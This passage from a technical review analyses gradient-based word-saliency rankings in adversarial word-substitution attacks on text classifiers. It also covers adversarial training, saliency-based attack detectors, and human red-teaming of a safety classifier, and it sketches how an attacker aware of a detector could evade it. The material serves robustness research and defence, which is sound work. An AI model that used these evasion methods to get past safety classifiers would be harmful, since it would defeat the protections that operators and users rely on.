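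Other recent attacks rank words without gradients. BeamAttack (*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, 2025) can use either LIME or a masking score. Belde and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 also compared only methods that rank words by querying the model. *One Word is Enough* uses gradients but leaves search models built on large language models to future work.

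For a model with billions of parameters, the older results are therefore more useful as a test method than as a prediction. An attacker with access to the weights could repeat Yoo and colleagues' comparison on it, using the same substitutes and constraints for random, gradient and masking orders. To avoid the problems above, the test would also need a fixed limit on changed words and query counts that include failed attacks.

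## Why gradient rankings miss words that matter

A gradient norm measures how strongly the loss reacts to a tiny change in a word's embedding, but an attacker needs to know how much damage replacing the word would do. The two can differ for several reasons, some of which are easy to fix.

### Long jumps in embedding space

A swap moves an embedding all the way to another word. Roth and colleagues point out that gradient scores assume a nearly linear loss and treat all other words as fixed, and they expect neither assumption to hold in most cases. If d is the change to the embedding and g the gradient, the change in the loss is

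g · d + ½ dᵀHd + smaller terms

where H describes how the gradient at the word changes as the word's own embedding moves. Doubling the length of the jump doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so an estimate that works for a close neighbour can fail for a distant one.

Some large errors in the gradient's estimates don't change how it ranks words. When Liang and colleagues changed "film" to "flim", the gradient predicted less than a sixtieth of the actual rise in the loss, but much of that error comes from the shape of the loss function. The model gave the class Film a probability p of 99.6%, which is a log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of 5.5. At that point, a small change in the loss corresponds to a change in the log-odds 1/(1 − p) = 250 times as large, so the predicted rise of 0.07 in the loss corresponds to a predicted fall of about 17 in the log-odds. The actual fall was at least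 10, so the estimate was reasonable on this scale. The conversion is the same for every word in the text, so it can't change their order.

Errors in the gradient estimates harm the ranking only if they vary from word to word. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) compared estimated and actual changes in loss for an LSTM on film review sentences. They wanted to lower the loss so that a model trained on the altered text would learn little from it.

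| State of the LSTM | Loss before swap | Loss after swap | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained on text with planted label hints | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Same, second result | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates have the right sign but are too small by factors of about 25, 300 and 11. The shape of the loss can't explain this, because the curve flattens as the loss falls, which should make a straight-line estimate too large. The score that Li and colleagues define leaves out the old word's embedding. If they computed these figures the same way, the figures aren't proper first-order estimates of the change, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

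Wu, Gao and colleagues give indirect evidence that distance matters in *GlitchMiner* (2024). They search for glitch tokens, which a language model can't reliably repeat, by estimating how uncertain each candidate would make the model. Their search considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. When they enlarged this neighbourhood, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens among its first 1,000 guesses, and they attribute the decline to worse estimates. Another possible reason is that glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space, as earlier researchers had observed, so a search that stays close to its last find might do well even with poor estimates.

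Staying among near neighbours is also hard in a word substitution attack, because the usual similarity threshold applies to counter-fitted vectors. Two words that are close in that vector space may be far apart in the victim model's embedding table.

### Measurements from inside language models

The most detailed measurements come from interpretability research. In activation patching, a researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output on a slightly different text, and measures the effect on the model's answer. Attribution patching estimates the same effect as g · d, where d is now the change in the component's output. This is the same calculation as HotFlip's pair score, applied to a component inside the network instead of a word.

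Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with actual effects on pairs of texts that differ by a random token or a swapped name. For the five components with the largest actual effects, average errors ran from 7% to 69% of the range of actual effects. The table shows some of these errors, along with the errors left after adding the second-order term, either once or in five small steps along the jump. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and in the fact task it has to recall a fact.

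| Model and task | First-order | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, and very little to the component itself. The entire network comes after a word embedding, so gradient estimates for word changes should have the same problem. But the fact task fits this explanation poorly. On Pythia-410M, averaging the gradient at ten points along the jump still left an error of 64%, although an exact average along the whole path would give the actual change. Either the model's output changes sharply between those points, or the estimated and measured effects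 weren't quite the same quantity.

Errors of this size can move a component a long way in a ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect, but the first-order estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order correction raised it to 12th.

This correction is a poor choice for an attacker because it takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass, while a single forward pass on the changed text gives the exact loss. Shortlisting words by gradient and then running the model on the shortlist, as Wallace and colleagues do, is still the better solution.

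First-order estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between the estimates and the actual effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line implied that the estimates were about twice as large as the actual effects. Even so, using them worked better than an established method for finding which parts of a network do a task.

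Attention can make a gradient estimate far too small. *AtP\** (2024) describes components that matter but receive scores near zero because an attention weight is saturated, meaning almost 0 or almost 1. Suppose a token attends to two others, and the first has an attention score 8 higher than the second. The softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9997, where the slope is only 0.0003. If a change makes the two scores equal, the weight falls by 0.5, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.003. A word whose replacement would redirect attention can therefore have a small gradient. *AtP\** corrects this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the rest of the network. This adds about as much computation as the attention part of a forward pass, but the change must be specified in advance, so the correction can improve a pair score but not a gradient norm.

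### Length without direction

Even if the loss were linear, ranking words by gradient norm would be unreliable. The gain from a swap is ‖g‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient g and the jump d, and the norm is only the first factor. So "superb" could rank first even though its only synonym had an estimated gain of zero.

The angle between a swap and the gradient matters a great deal in a space with 768 dimensions. A random direction there typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the gradient, positive or negative, so a swap in a random direction has about 4% of the maximum effect implied by the gradient norm. The best of five random directions has a cosine of about 0.04 on average, and the best of fifty about 0.08. If all swaps are the same length, a word with fifty substitutes could therefore match a word with five substitutes and twice the gradient norm. Real synonyms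 don't lie in random directions, but they aren't selected to align with the gradient either.

The pair score fixes this by computing g · d for each available swap. Roth and colleagues prefer this product to the cosine alone because the length of d matters as well as its direction.

### Words without useful substitutes

A sensitive word may have no substitutes. At the strict threshold in the TextAttack developers' benchmark, this is true of most words in the counter-fitted vocabulary. Such a word does little harm by itself, because the basic loop skips it without running the model. A word with only weak substitutes is worse, because testing them takes queries and the attacker may make a change that uses up part of the similarity limit for little gain.

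An attack can drop words that have no allowed substitutes before ranking, without querying the model. But to find words whose substitutes have little effect, it has to score each word together with a substitute, or measure the effect of the substitution as PWWS does.

The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much gradient rankings lose by ignoring substitutes. On Yelp reviews with HowNet, greedy search changed fewer words than random order. Masking, which measures a word's effect instead of estimating it from the gradient, achieved 17 percentage points more of that reduction than the gradient ranking did. PWWS, which also takes the substitutes into account, achieved a further 33. This is only one setting, and masking differs from a gradient norm in more than accuracy, but the results suggest that better gradients alone would not close most of the gap.

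### Strong pieces in long words

Averaging the gradient norms of a word's pieces can hide one large norm. Adding the norms or taking the largest would avoid this. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, which may well carry the opinion in a review. The benchmark's gradient ranking used averages, so it probably understated how well gradients can rank such words. The benchmark did not test sums, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it should be small on SNLI, whose image captions consist mostly of common words.

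### Whether confidence defeats the ranking

A very confident model has a nearly flat loss, and it is tempting to conclude that its gradients can't rank anything. With two classes this is wrong. Let m be the true class's lead over the other class in the model's raw scores. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient at word i is

−(1 − p) ∇ᵢm

The factor 1 − p is the same at every position. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9999 reduces it from 0.4 to 0.0001, which by itself makes every score 4,000 times smaller but leaves their order unchanged. This applies to gradient norms, gradient times embedding and pair scores.

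Rounding can change the word ranking when the model is very confident. A program typically multiplies the gradient of the true class's raw score by p − 1 and that of the other class by 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the true class. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the true class's score leads by more than about 17. The true class's factor then becomes zero while the other class's is still a tiny positive number, so the gradient loses one of its two terms and the order of the words can change. In 16-bit arithmetic this happens at a lead of about 8, or a confidence just under 99.98%. At still larger leads the whole gradient rounds to zero, a failure that *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes for image classifiers.

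An attacker can avoid this problem by differentiating the lead m instead of the loss, which still takes only one backward pass. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, instead rescale the raw scores before computing the loss. They divide the scores by the lead, treated as a constant, and multiply them by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors small. They report that this loss produces stronger attacks on image classifiers than the ordinary one.

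Results in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) appear to contradict the two-class argument. Raina and colleagues multiplied the raw scores of a film review classifier by a large constant, which raised its average confidence to 99.98% without changing any prediction. The classifier's accuracy under attack by TextFooler was then 54.4%, up from 17.8% before the rescaling. The word rankings for the two versions had an average correlation of 0.29 with TextFooler and 0.28 with PWWS. Raina and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients.

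But TextFooler scores words by deleting them and PWWS by masking them, so neither attack computes a gradient. In exact arithmetic, rescaling couldn't reorder their scores either, because with two classes a larger lead in raw score always means a higher probability. Rounding is a likelier cause, though this is untested. If the probability is stored as exactly 1 both with and without a word, that word scores zero, and the attack has to order many tied words arbitrarily. Substitutes tie in the same way, so the ranking probably explains only part of the lost success. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the raw scores to a sensible confidence before attacking, TextFooler again reduced accuracy to 17.8%.

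With more than two classes, confidence really can change the order. The derivation by Yu and colleagues shows that the gradient of the loss is then a mixture,

Σₖ pₖ ∇(zₖ − z_y)

where z_y is the raw score of the true class and the sum runs over the wrong classes k, each weighted by its probability. Take three classes with probabilities of 0.90 for the true class A, 0.08 for B and 0.02 for C, and two words whose embeddings are single numbers. The slopes in this invented example are the rates at which B and C gain on A as the embedding increases.

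| Word | Slope for B | Slope for C | Loss gradient | Loss gradient with raw scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

The first word has a gradient of zero because its effects on B and C cancel (0.08 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0). Yet lowering its embedding by 1 raises C by 4 relative to A, enough to overcome A's lead of 3.8. The second word ranks at the top, although its embedding would have to move by almost 5 to change the answer. Doubling the raw scores raises the model's confidence to 99.2% and gives B much more weight relative to C, and the first word then moves to the top of the ranking.

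An attacker can avoid the cancellation by computing a separate gradient for each wrong class and ranking words by the class easiest to reach. This takes two backward passes on SNLI and three on AG News, far fewer than masking every word of a long text would take.

### Explaining an answer and changing it

Most research on the faithfulness of saliency tests whether the scores identify the words a prediction depends on. An attacker instead needs words that can be replaced with an allowed substitute to change the prediction. If a review calls a film "superb", "moving" and "wonderful", a good explanation should highlight all three, but replacing only one may leave the prediction unchanged. Conversely, a word that contributes little to the prediction can have a substitute that changes it greatly.

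In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score while the model's answer stayed the same, often leaving only one or two words. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model became more confident in its answer. The remaining words made no sense to people and often weren't the ones that had scored highest in the full text. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the model. For an attacker, it mainly means that scores from the full text become unreliable as the text changes, and that a ranking may be useful even if it makes no sense to people.

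A model can also be built so that its gradients mislead. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a model with a second network that had large gradients at chosen words but almost no influence on the output. The merged model made essentially the same predictions, but its saliency scores pointed to irrelevant words such as stop words. Its gradients also misled HotFlip's choices. Deletion and masking scores should be largely unaffected because they depend only on the model's outputs. Two models can therefore agree on practically every text and still give an attacker different gradient rankings.

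Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, planted tokens in the training data that determined the label, checked that the model had learned to rely on them, and tested whether saliency methods ranked them at the top. Some of the most popular settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well on BERT. A planted token meets both standards, since the model relies on it and changing it changes the answer. Ordinary reviews seldom contain a word that decisive, so success on this test doesn't guarantee a good ranking for an attack.

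Newer tests disagree about how closely gradients follow actual effects. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) examined eight solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote to school mathematics problems. The researchers scaled down the internal state of one token at one layer and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Where the actual effects were largest, the median effect was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. Shrinking a state towards zero is a gradual form of erasure, so this result supports using gradient times state to explain what the model uses. It is weaker evidence about replacing one word with another, which moves the embedding in a different direction.

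*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns images and written instructions into robot actions, and found that the correlation between estimated and actual effects was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. One type of change to the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect but a negative measured effect. For the other types, the estimates were fairly good in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. The paper concludes that the reliability of the estimates depends on the model, so an attacker should check a sample of them against real runs before relying on a gradient ranking.

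### What could explain the SNLI result

These causes help narrow down the possible explanations for the strangest result in the benchmark. On SNLI, attacks that followed the gradient order succeeded 14 percentage points less often than attacks in random order when the substitutes came from HowNet, but slightly more often when they came from the other two sources. The explanations below are untested.

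The similarity limit could be responsible. SNLI's second sentences are short, so one or two loose substitutions may use up the whole limit. If large gradients tend to fall on words with many loose HowNet substitutes, such as the nouns in a caption, the attack would use up the limit on those words before changing the one that flips the answer. WordNet synonyms and counter-fitted neighbours are closer in meaning, so they would use up less of the limit. Rerunning the attack without the limit would test this, because the gap should nearly vanish if the limit is the cause.

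Another possible cause is that the ranking mixes gradients for different labels, since SNLI has three. A change that makes "contradicts" more likely may make "follows from" less likely, and the two effects can cancel, as in the example above. The ranking would be equally poor with every replacement source, but this would matter most with HowNet, which gives the attacker the most positions and substitutes to choose from. If this is the cause, ranking by a separate gradient for each wrong label should remove much of the loss.

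Neither explanation easily accounts for the size of the gap. When Li, Ma and colleagues reversed their masking order in BERT-ATTACK, on a similar task with sentence pairs, success was only about 8 points lower than with random order. The gradient order would have to be more harmful than a deliberately reversed ranking, although the two attacks used different substitutes and constraints. A fault in the run is therefore a serious possibility. The simplest test would be to repeat the attack with the same settings, and a log of the positions visited would show whether the order was the same for all three replacement sources.

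## Using word saliency to train, detect and test

Defenders can use the same saliency scores as attackers. They can run a fast attack to produce training data, search the saliency of an incoming text for signs of an attack, or show human testers which words to change. A ranking too rough for the best attacks may still be good enough for some of these uses.

### Training on cheap attacks

Adversarial training adds texts that fooled the model to its training data, with the right labels. Developers need thousands of these texts, and fresh ones as the model changes, so the method is practical only if the attack is fast. Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for Attacking to Training, to meet this need:

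1. Train the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the ordinary texts.
2. Shuffle the training texts and attack them in turn. Rank each text's words by the L1 norm of the gradient, then replace them from the top with counter-fitted neighbours until the model's answer changes. If the attack fails, skip the text.
3. Stop when the successful attacks amount to 20% of the training set, or when no texts are left.
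4. Train for one epoch on the ordinary and adversarial texts together, with equal weight on each kind. Return to step 2 until the model has had three such epochs.

On 1,000 IMDB reviews, A2T took 5,988 seconds, compared with 8,760 for TextFooler with a gradient ranking and 17,268 for TextFooler with its usual deletion ranking. The switch to gradient ranking therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the time A2T saves. Much of the rest probably comes from A2T's similarity check, which uses a small model that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder.

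The time saved adds up during training. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, so each round requires 4,000 successful attacks. A2T fooled an ordinary BERT model on 42.9% of test reviews, and at that rate the first round would require attacking about 9,300 reviews. This would take 15 to 16 hours at A2T's measured speed and about 45 hours at TextFooler's.

The table shows how often five attacks succeeded against BERT before and after training with A2T. The training used examples from only the first attack. The particle swarm attack takes its substitute words from HowNet.

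| Attack | IMDB | Movie Reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

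On IMDB, the training made the model clearly harder to fool with all four unfamiliar attacks. On the other datasets, it made little difference to most of these attacks, and TextFooler did slightly better on Yelp than before the training. Some of the attacks that still succeed may change the meaning of the text, for example by replacing "riveting" with "baffling". Training on close synonyms shouldn't teach a model to keep its answer after such a change.

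Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained model on TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT model on IMDB, and it classified 94.0% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler on the retrained model itself, the attack still succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. Old adversarial examples are therefore a poor test of a defence, because a new search can find different ones.

The training did little harm to ordinary accuracy, which rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and fell from 90.29% to 90.16% on SNLI. When Yoo and Qi took the replacements from a masked language model instead, SNLI accuracy fell to 87.87%, perhaps because more of those replacements changed the right answer.

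Adversarial training needs a ranking that takes little compute more than it needs a perfect one. If a poor ranking makes an attack fail, the developer can move on to the next training text, whereas an attacker may have one particular text to change. The developer also doesn't need to attack most of the training texts successfully, since in tests on IMDB, attacking more than 20% of the training set did not make the model more robust. A2T also takes its replacements from counter-fitted neighbours, and in the TextAttack developers' benchmark, the order in which words were changed made little difference to the success of attacks using such neighbours.

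By the same argument, A2T may not need gradients. Yoo and Qi did not train a model on attacks that change words in random order, so their results support low-compute attacks in general more than they support gradient ranking.

### Masking the words that rank highest

A defender can also leave the model as it is and try to catch adversarial texts when they arrive. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, by Bryan Tuck and Rakesh Verma, presents a detector that works as follows:

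1. Run the text through the model and average the final-layer vectors of its tokens, which gives one vector for the whole text.
2. Rank the words by the gradient norm for the model's predicted label, and take the top 20.
3. Mask each of these words separately and compute the text's vector again. The word's sensitivity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors.
4. Feed the sensitivities and the gradient scores, in the order of the words in the text, to a small recurrent network trained to tell adversarial texts from ordinary ones.

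In the paper's example, an attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible" in "The film was severely awful". Masking "terrible" moves the vector by 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original sentence moves it by 0.014.

Tuck and Verma used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines, to test whether a ranking recovers the words that an attacker changed. A changed word at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) points, so first place adds 1 point and third place 0.5. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total, which occurs when all the changed words rank above the unchanged ones. If an attacker changed two words and they rank first and third, the score is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92. If they rank fifth and tenth, it is 0.41.

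The gradient ranking generally scored highest, ahead of a random selection and two rankings that use attention. It scored above 0.7 for TextFooler's changes to AG News texts when the victim was RoBERTa, while integrated gradients scored only about 0.64, regardless of the number of steps. On Yelp, the top 20 words by gradient included more than 80% of the changed words when the attacker had changed six or fewer. The attention ranking included less than 40% of the changed words in the most heavily altered reviews.

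The gradient ranking works better for detection than its mixed record in attacks might suggest, but detection is easier in one respect. The detector scores the text after the substitution, whereas an attacker scores the original words. Substitutes tend to be rarer than the words they replace, so more of them are split into several pieces. The detector adds up the gradient norms of those pieces, which can raise the substitutes' scores. Some of the ranking's success may therefore come from spotting unusual words, though the paper did not test this.

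The next table gives detection accuracy, averaged over three datasets and two victim models. Half of the test texts were adversarial, so random guessing would score 50%. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The sharpness detector measures how much small changes to the embeddings can raise the loss.

| Detector | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
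|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, gradient norm | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| GPS, Grad-SAM | 79.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% |
| GPS, attention rollout | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| GPS, random words | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| TextShield | 81.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| Sharpness | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.9% |

Random masking detects adversarial texts much better than guessing does, because these texts are unstable throughout. Masking randomly chosen words moved the vector by an average of 0.013 in ordinary texts and 0.026 in adversarial ones. Masking the words with the largest gradients moved it by almost the same amounts, 0.014 and 0.028. A detector can therefore flag an adversarial text without finding the changed words. On IMDB, random masking detected DeepWordBug's misspellings with about 93% accuracy.

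The detector that uses gradients to rank words for masking is about 11 percentage points more accurate than the one that masks words at random. This gain could come from masking better-chosen words, from the gradient scores that the detector also receives as input, or both. The random-masking detector receives a constant in place of those scores.

Gradient scores could reveal an attack even without masking. Most attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, often when its confidence in the new answer is still low. Loss gradients shrink as confidence rises (with two classes, by a factor of 40 between 60% and 99%, all else being equal), so a detector that uses them may partly be measuring low confidence. Tuck and Verma could have separated the two effects by giving the random version the same gradient scores, or by testing the detector on ordinary texts that the model classifies with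 low confidence.

The detector also has to work on attacks missing from its training data. When Tuck and Verma trained it on TextFooler and tested it on BERT-ATTACK, it reached an F1 score of 0.839. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are adversarial with the share of adversarial texts caught, and 1 is perfect. After training on DeepWordBug alone, the detector scored only 0.649 on BERT-ATTACK, so training on misspellings did not transfer well to word substitutions. Moving from Yelp to IMDB lowered the score only slightly, from 0.883 to 0.878.

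A detector with good accuracy can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. GPS with gradients averaged 88.5% accuracy over all 18 settings. If it made mistakes equally often on adversarial and unaltered text, and 1 text in 100 were adversarial, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Detecting an attack and undoing it

TextShield, by Shen and colleagues, uses saliency alone to detect an attack, then tries to restore the right answer. It computes four scores for each word: the plain gradient; integrated gradients; guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients; and layer-wise relevance propagation, which compares the input with a neutral reference. A separate LSTM processes each series of scores, and a final layer combines their outputs to classify the text as attacked or clean.

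If the verdict is "adversarial", TextShield replaces suspicious words with their most frequent synonyms and runs the victim model again. A word is suspicious if its plain gradient score exceeds

min + β(max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the text. A β of 0.4 worked best on AG News. Shen and colleagues write that every word becomes a suspect at β = 1, but under this formula none does.

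Shen and colleagues trained their detector, TextShield, on attacks other than the one used to test it. With BERT as the victim, its F1 scores ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% across three datasets and four attacks, on average 3.1 points higher than those of an earlier detector that uses the model's output scores. They took the earlier detector's figures from its own paper, so the small lead may partly reflect different test conditions. Tuck and Verma could not find TextShield's code, so they rebuilt it, and their version was 73% to 92% accurate on other victim models.

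TextShield's correction step restores many of the correct predictions that attacks had changed. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy on TextFooler's adversarial examples from 28.0% to 86.5%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%. Correction was less effective against BERT-ATTACK, where accuracy on AG News examples rose from 9.6% to 63.0%, even though the detector had trained on examples from that attack. Detection was also weaker for attacks that rewrite whole sentences, with F1 scores between about 77% and 81%.

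Shen and colleagues tested how much the plain gradient contributes by removing one score at a time, with a convolutional network on AG News. Removing the plain gradient lowered accuracy on adversarial texts the most, by 6.4 to 8.9 points. The choice of words to correct also matters, but when they replaced nouns and verbs regardless of saliency, accuracy was only 5.8 to 7.0 points lower than with the gradient threshold.

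Adversarial examples often depend on an exact combination of words, so almost any further substitution can break them. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) uses this fragility to detect attacks without saliency, by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms and taking a vote over the model's predictions. In tests on AG News texts altered by TextFooler, random synonyms restored many correct predictions, and they reduced accuracy on unaltered texts only slightly. A defender who wants to use saliency should therefore compare it with random substitution, just as an attacker should compare a saliency ranking with a random order.

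### An attacker who knows the detector

Neither Tuck and Verma nor Shen and colleagues tested their saliency detector against an attacker who tries to evade it as well as fool the victim model. Their transfer tests used attacks that were unfamiliar to the detectors, but these too were designed only to fool the victim model.

Such an attacker only needs to change the goal function so that the search continues until a text both fools the victim and passes the detector. Checking each promising candidate then takes more computation; GPS, for example, needs 21 forward passes and a backward pass with its usual 20 words. But the attacker can try many substitutions for the same text, and a detector with an error rate of about 10% may well miss one of them.

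Loss gradients shrink as a model becomes more confident, so an attacker could reduce them more directly by continuing to replace words after the victim's answer changes, until the model is confident in the wrong answer. TextShield differentiates the probability instead of the loss, but the effect is similar. With two classes, that gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence in its answer. This product is about 24 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.6. HotFlip showed that an attack can make a model 90% confident in a wrong answer, though it could change characters far more freely than most attacks can change words.

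This method could fail because the extra replacements would alter more of the text and might leave other traces. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues also planted misleading gradients in the model, which an attacker who can change only the text can't do. Still, the gap between old and fresh TextFooler examples in Yoo and Qi's experiment shows that a defence can handle almost every stored example and remain easy to beat with a new search, even one that doesn't target the defence's weak points.

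### People choosing the words

People can also write adversarial examples, and they are better placed than a similarity filter to judge whether a change preserves meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing individual words in IMDB reviews. The screen showed the model's confidence after each change and coloured the words by masking score, though participants could switch the colours off.

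The participants fooled the model on 48.8% of 170 reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler. They were told to preserve the meaning, but other people judged that only 58% of their successful texts had kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler. The participants needed 10.9 queries on average, while some automatic attacks used thousands. That count can't include the queries used to colour the words, because masking takes one query per word and most reviews have far more than 11 words.

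Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, used the same data to ask whether people choose salient words. They kept only the texts that had preserved their sentiment, and found three correlations:

- Between a word's saliency and how late the participant replaced it: −0.05.
- Between the average saliency of the replaced words and the success of the attack: 0.26.
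- Between that average and the fall in the model's confidence: 0.12.

The first correlation is close to zero, so participants did not work down the list of salient words as the basic loop does. The second suggests that replacing salient words helped, though saliency explains only about 7% of the variation in success (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Mozes and colleagues conclude that people tend to use saliency, but say they can't be certain the participants looked at the colours.

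None of the three correlations compares the words participants replaced with the words they left alone. If a person picked five salient words out of 200 and replaced them in no particular order, the first correlation would be about zero. The data therefore show that people don't follow a saliency ranking strictly, but not how much saliency influences which words they choose. The study also measured saliency by masking words, so it can't show whether gradients would have been a better or worse guide.

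The participants differed more clearly from the automatic attacks in the replacements they chose. TextFooler's substitutes were typically about 12 times rarer than the original words, while people's were less than twice as rare. A detector that depends on unusual words might therefore miss more of the human examples.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would let through, with the help of a tool that highlights words by gradient. They could rewrite a passage freely as long as it still described an injury, so the results were adversarial examples in a looser sense than those of a synonym attack.

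The tool highlighted in yellow the tokens with the largest gradients of the classifier's output. When a contractor clicked on a token, a menu offered replacements from a masked language model, sorted by how much each one lowered the classifier's score. The contractor could also insert tokens or type changes by hand. Much as in the basic loop, gradients suggested which position to change and runs of the classifier ranked the replacements, but a person made the final decision on the position and the replacement.

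Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time contractors took to find one adversarial example, with and without the tool. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool reduced the time by 35% for the first classifier and 41% for the second. Ziegler and colleagues did not test the highlighting and the menu separately, so the gradient may have contributed little to the reduction. A contractor with only the menu could have clicked on each token in turn and seen the measured effect of every suggestion. A fair test would give some contractors the menu with the real highlights and others the same menu with random highlights.

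Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to fool the classifier (see the second row of the table). The training used 4,904 texts rewritten with the tool, along with other adversarial examples. It had no measurable effect on ordinary failures, which were already rare. In a test set made without an attacker, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after the training.
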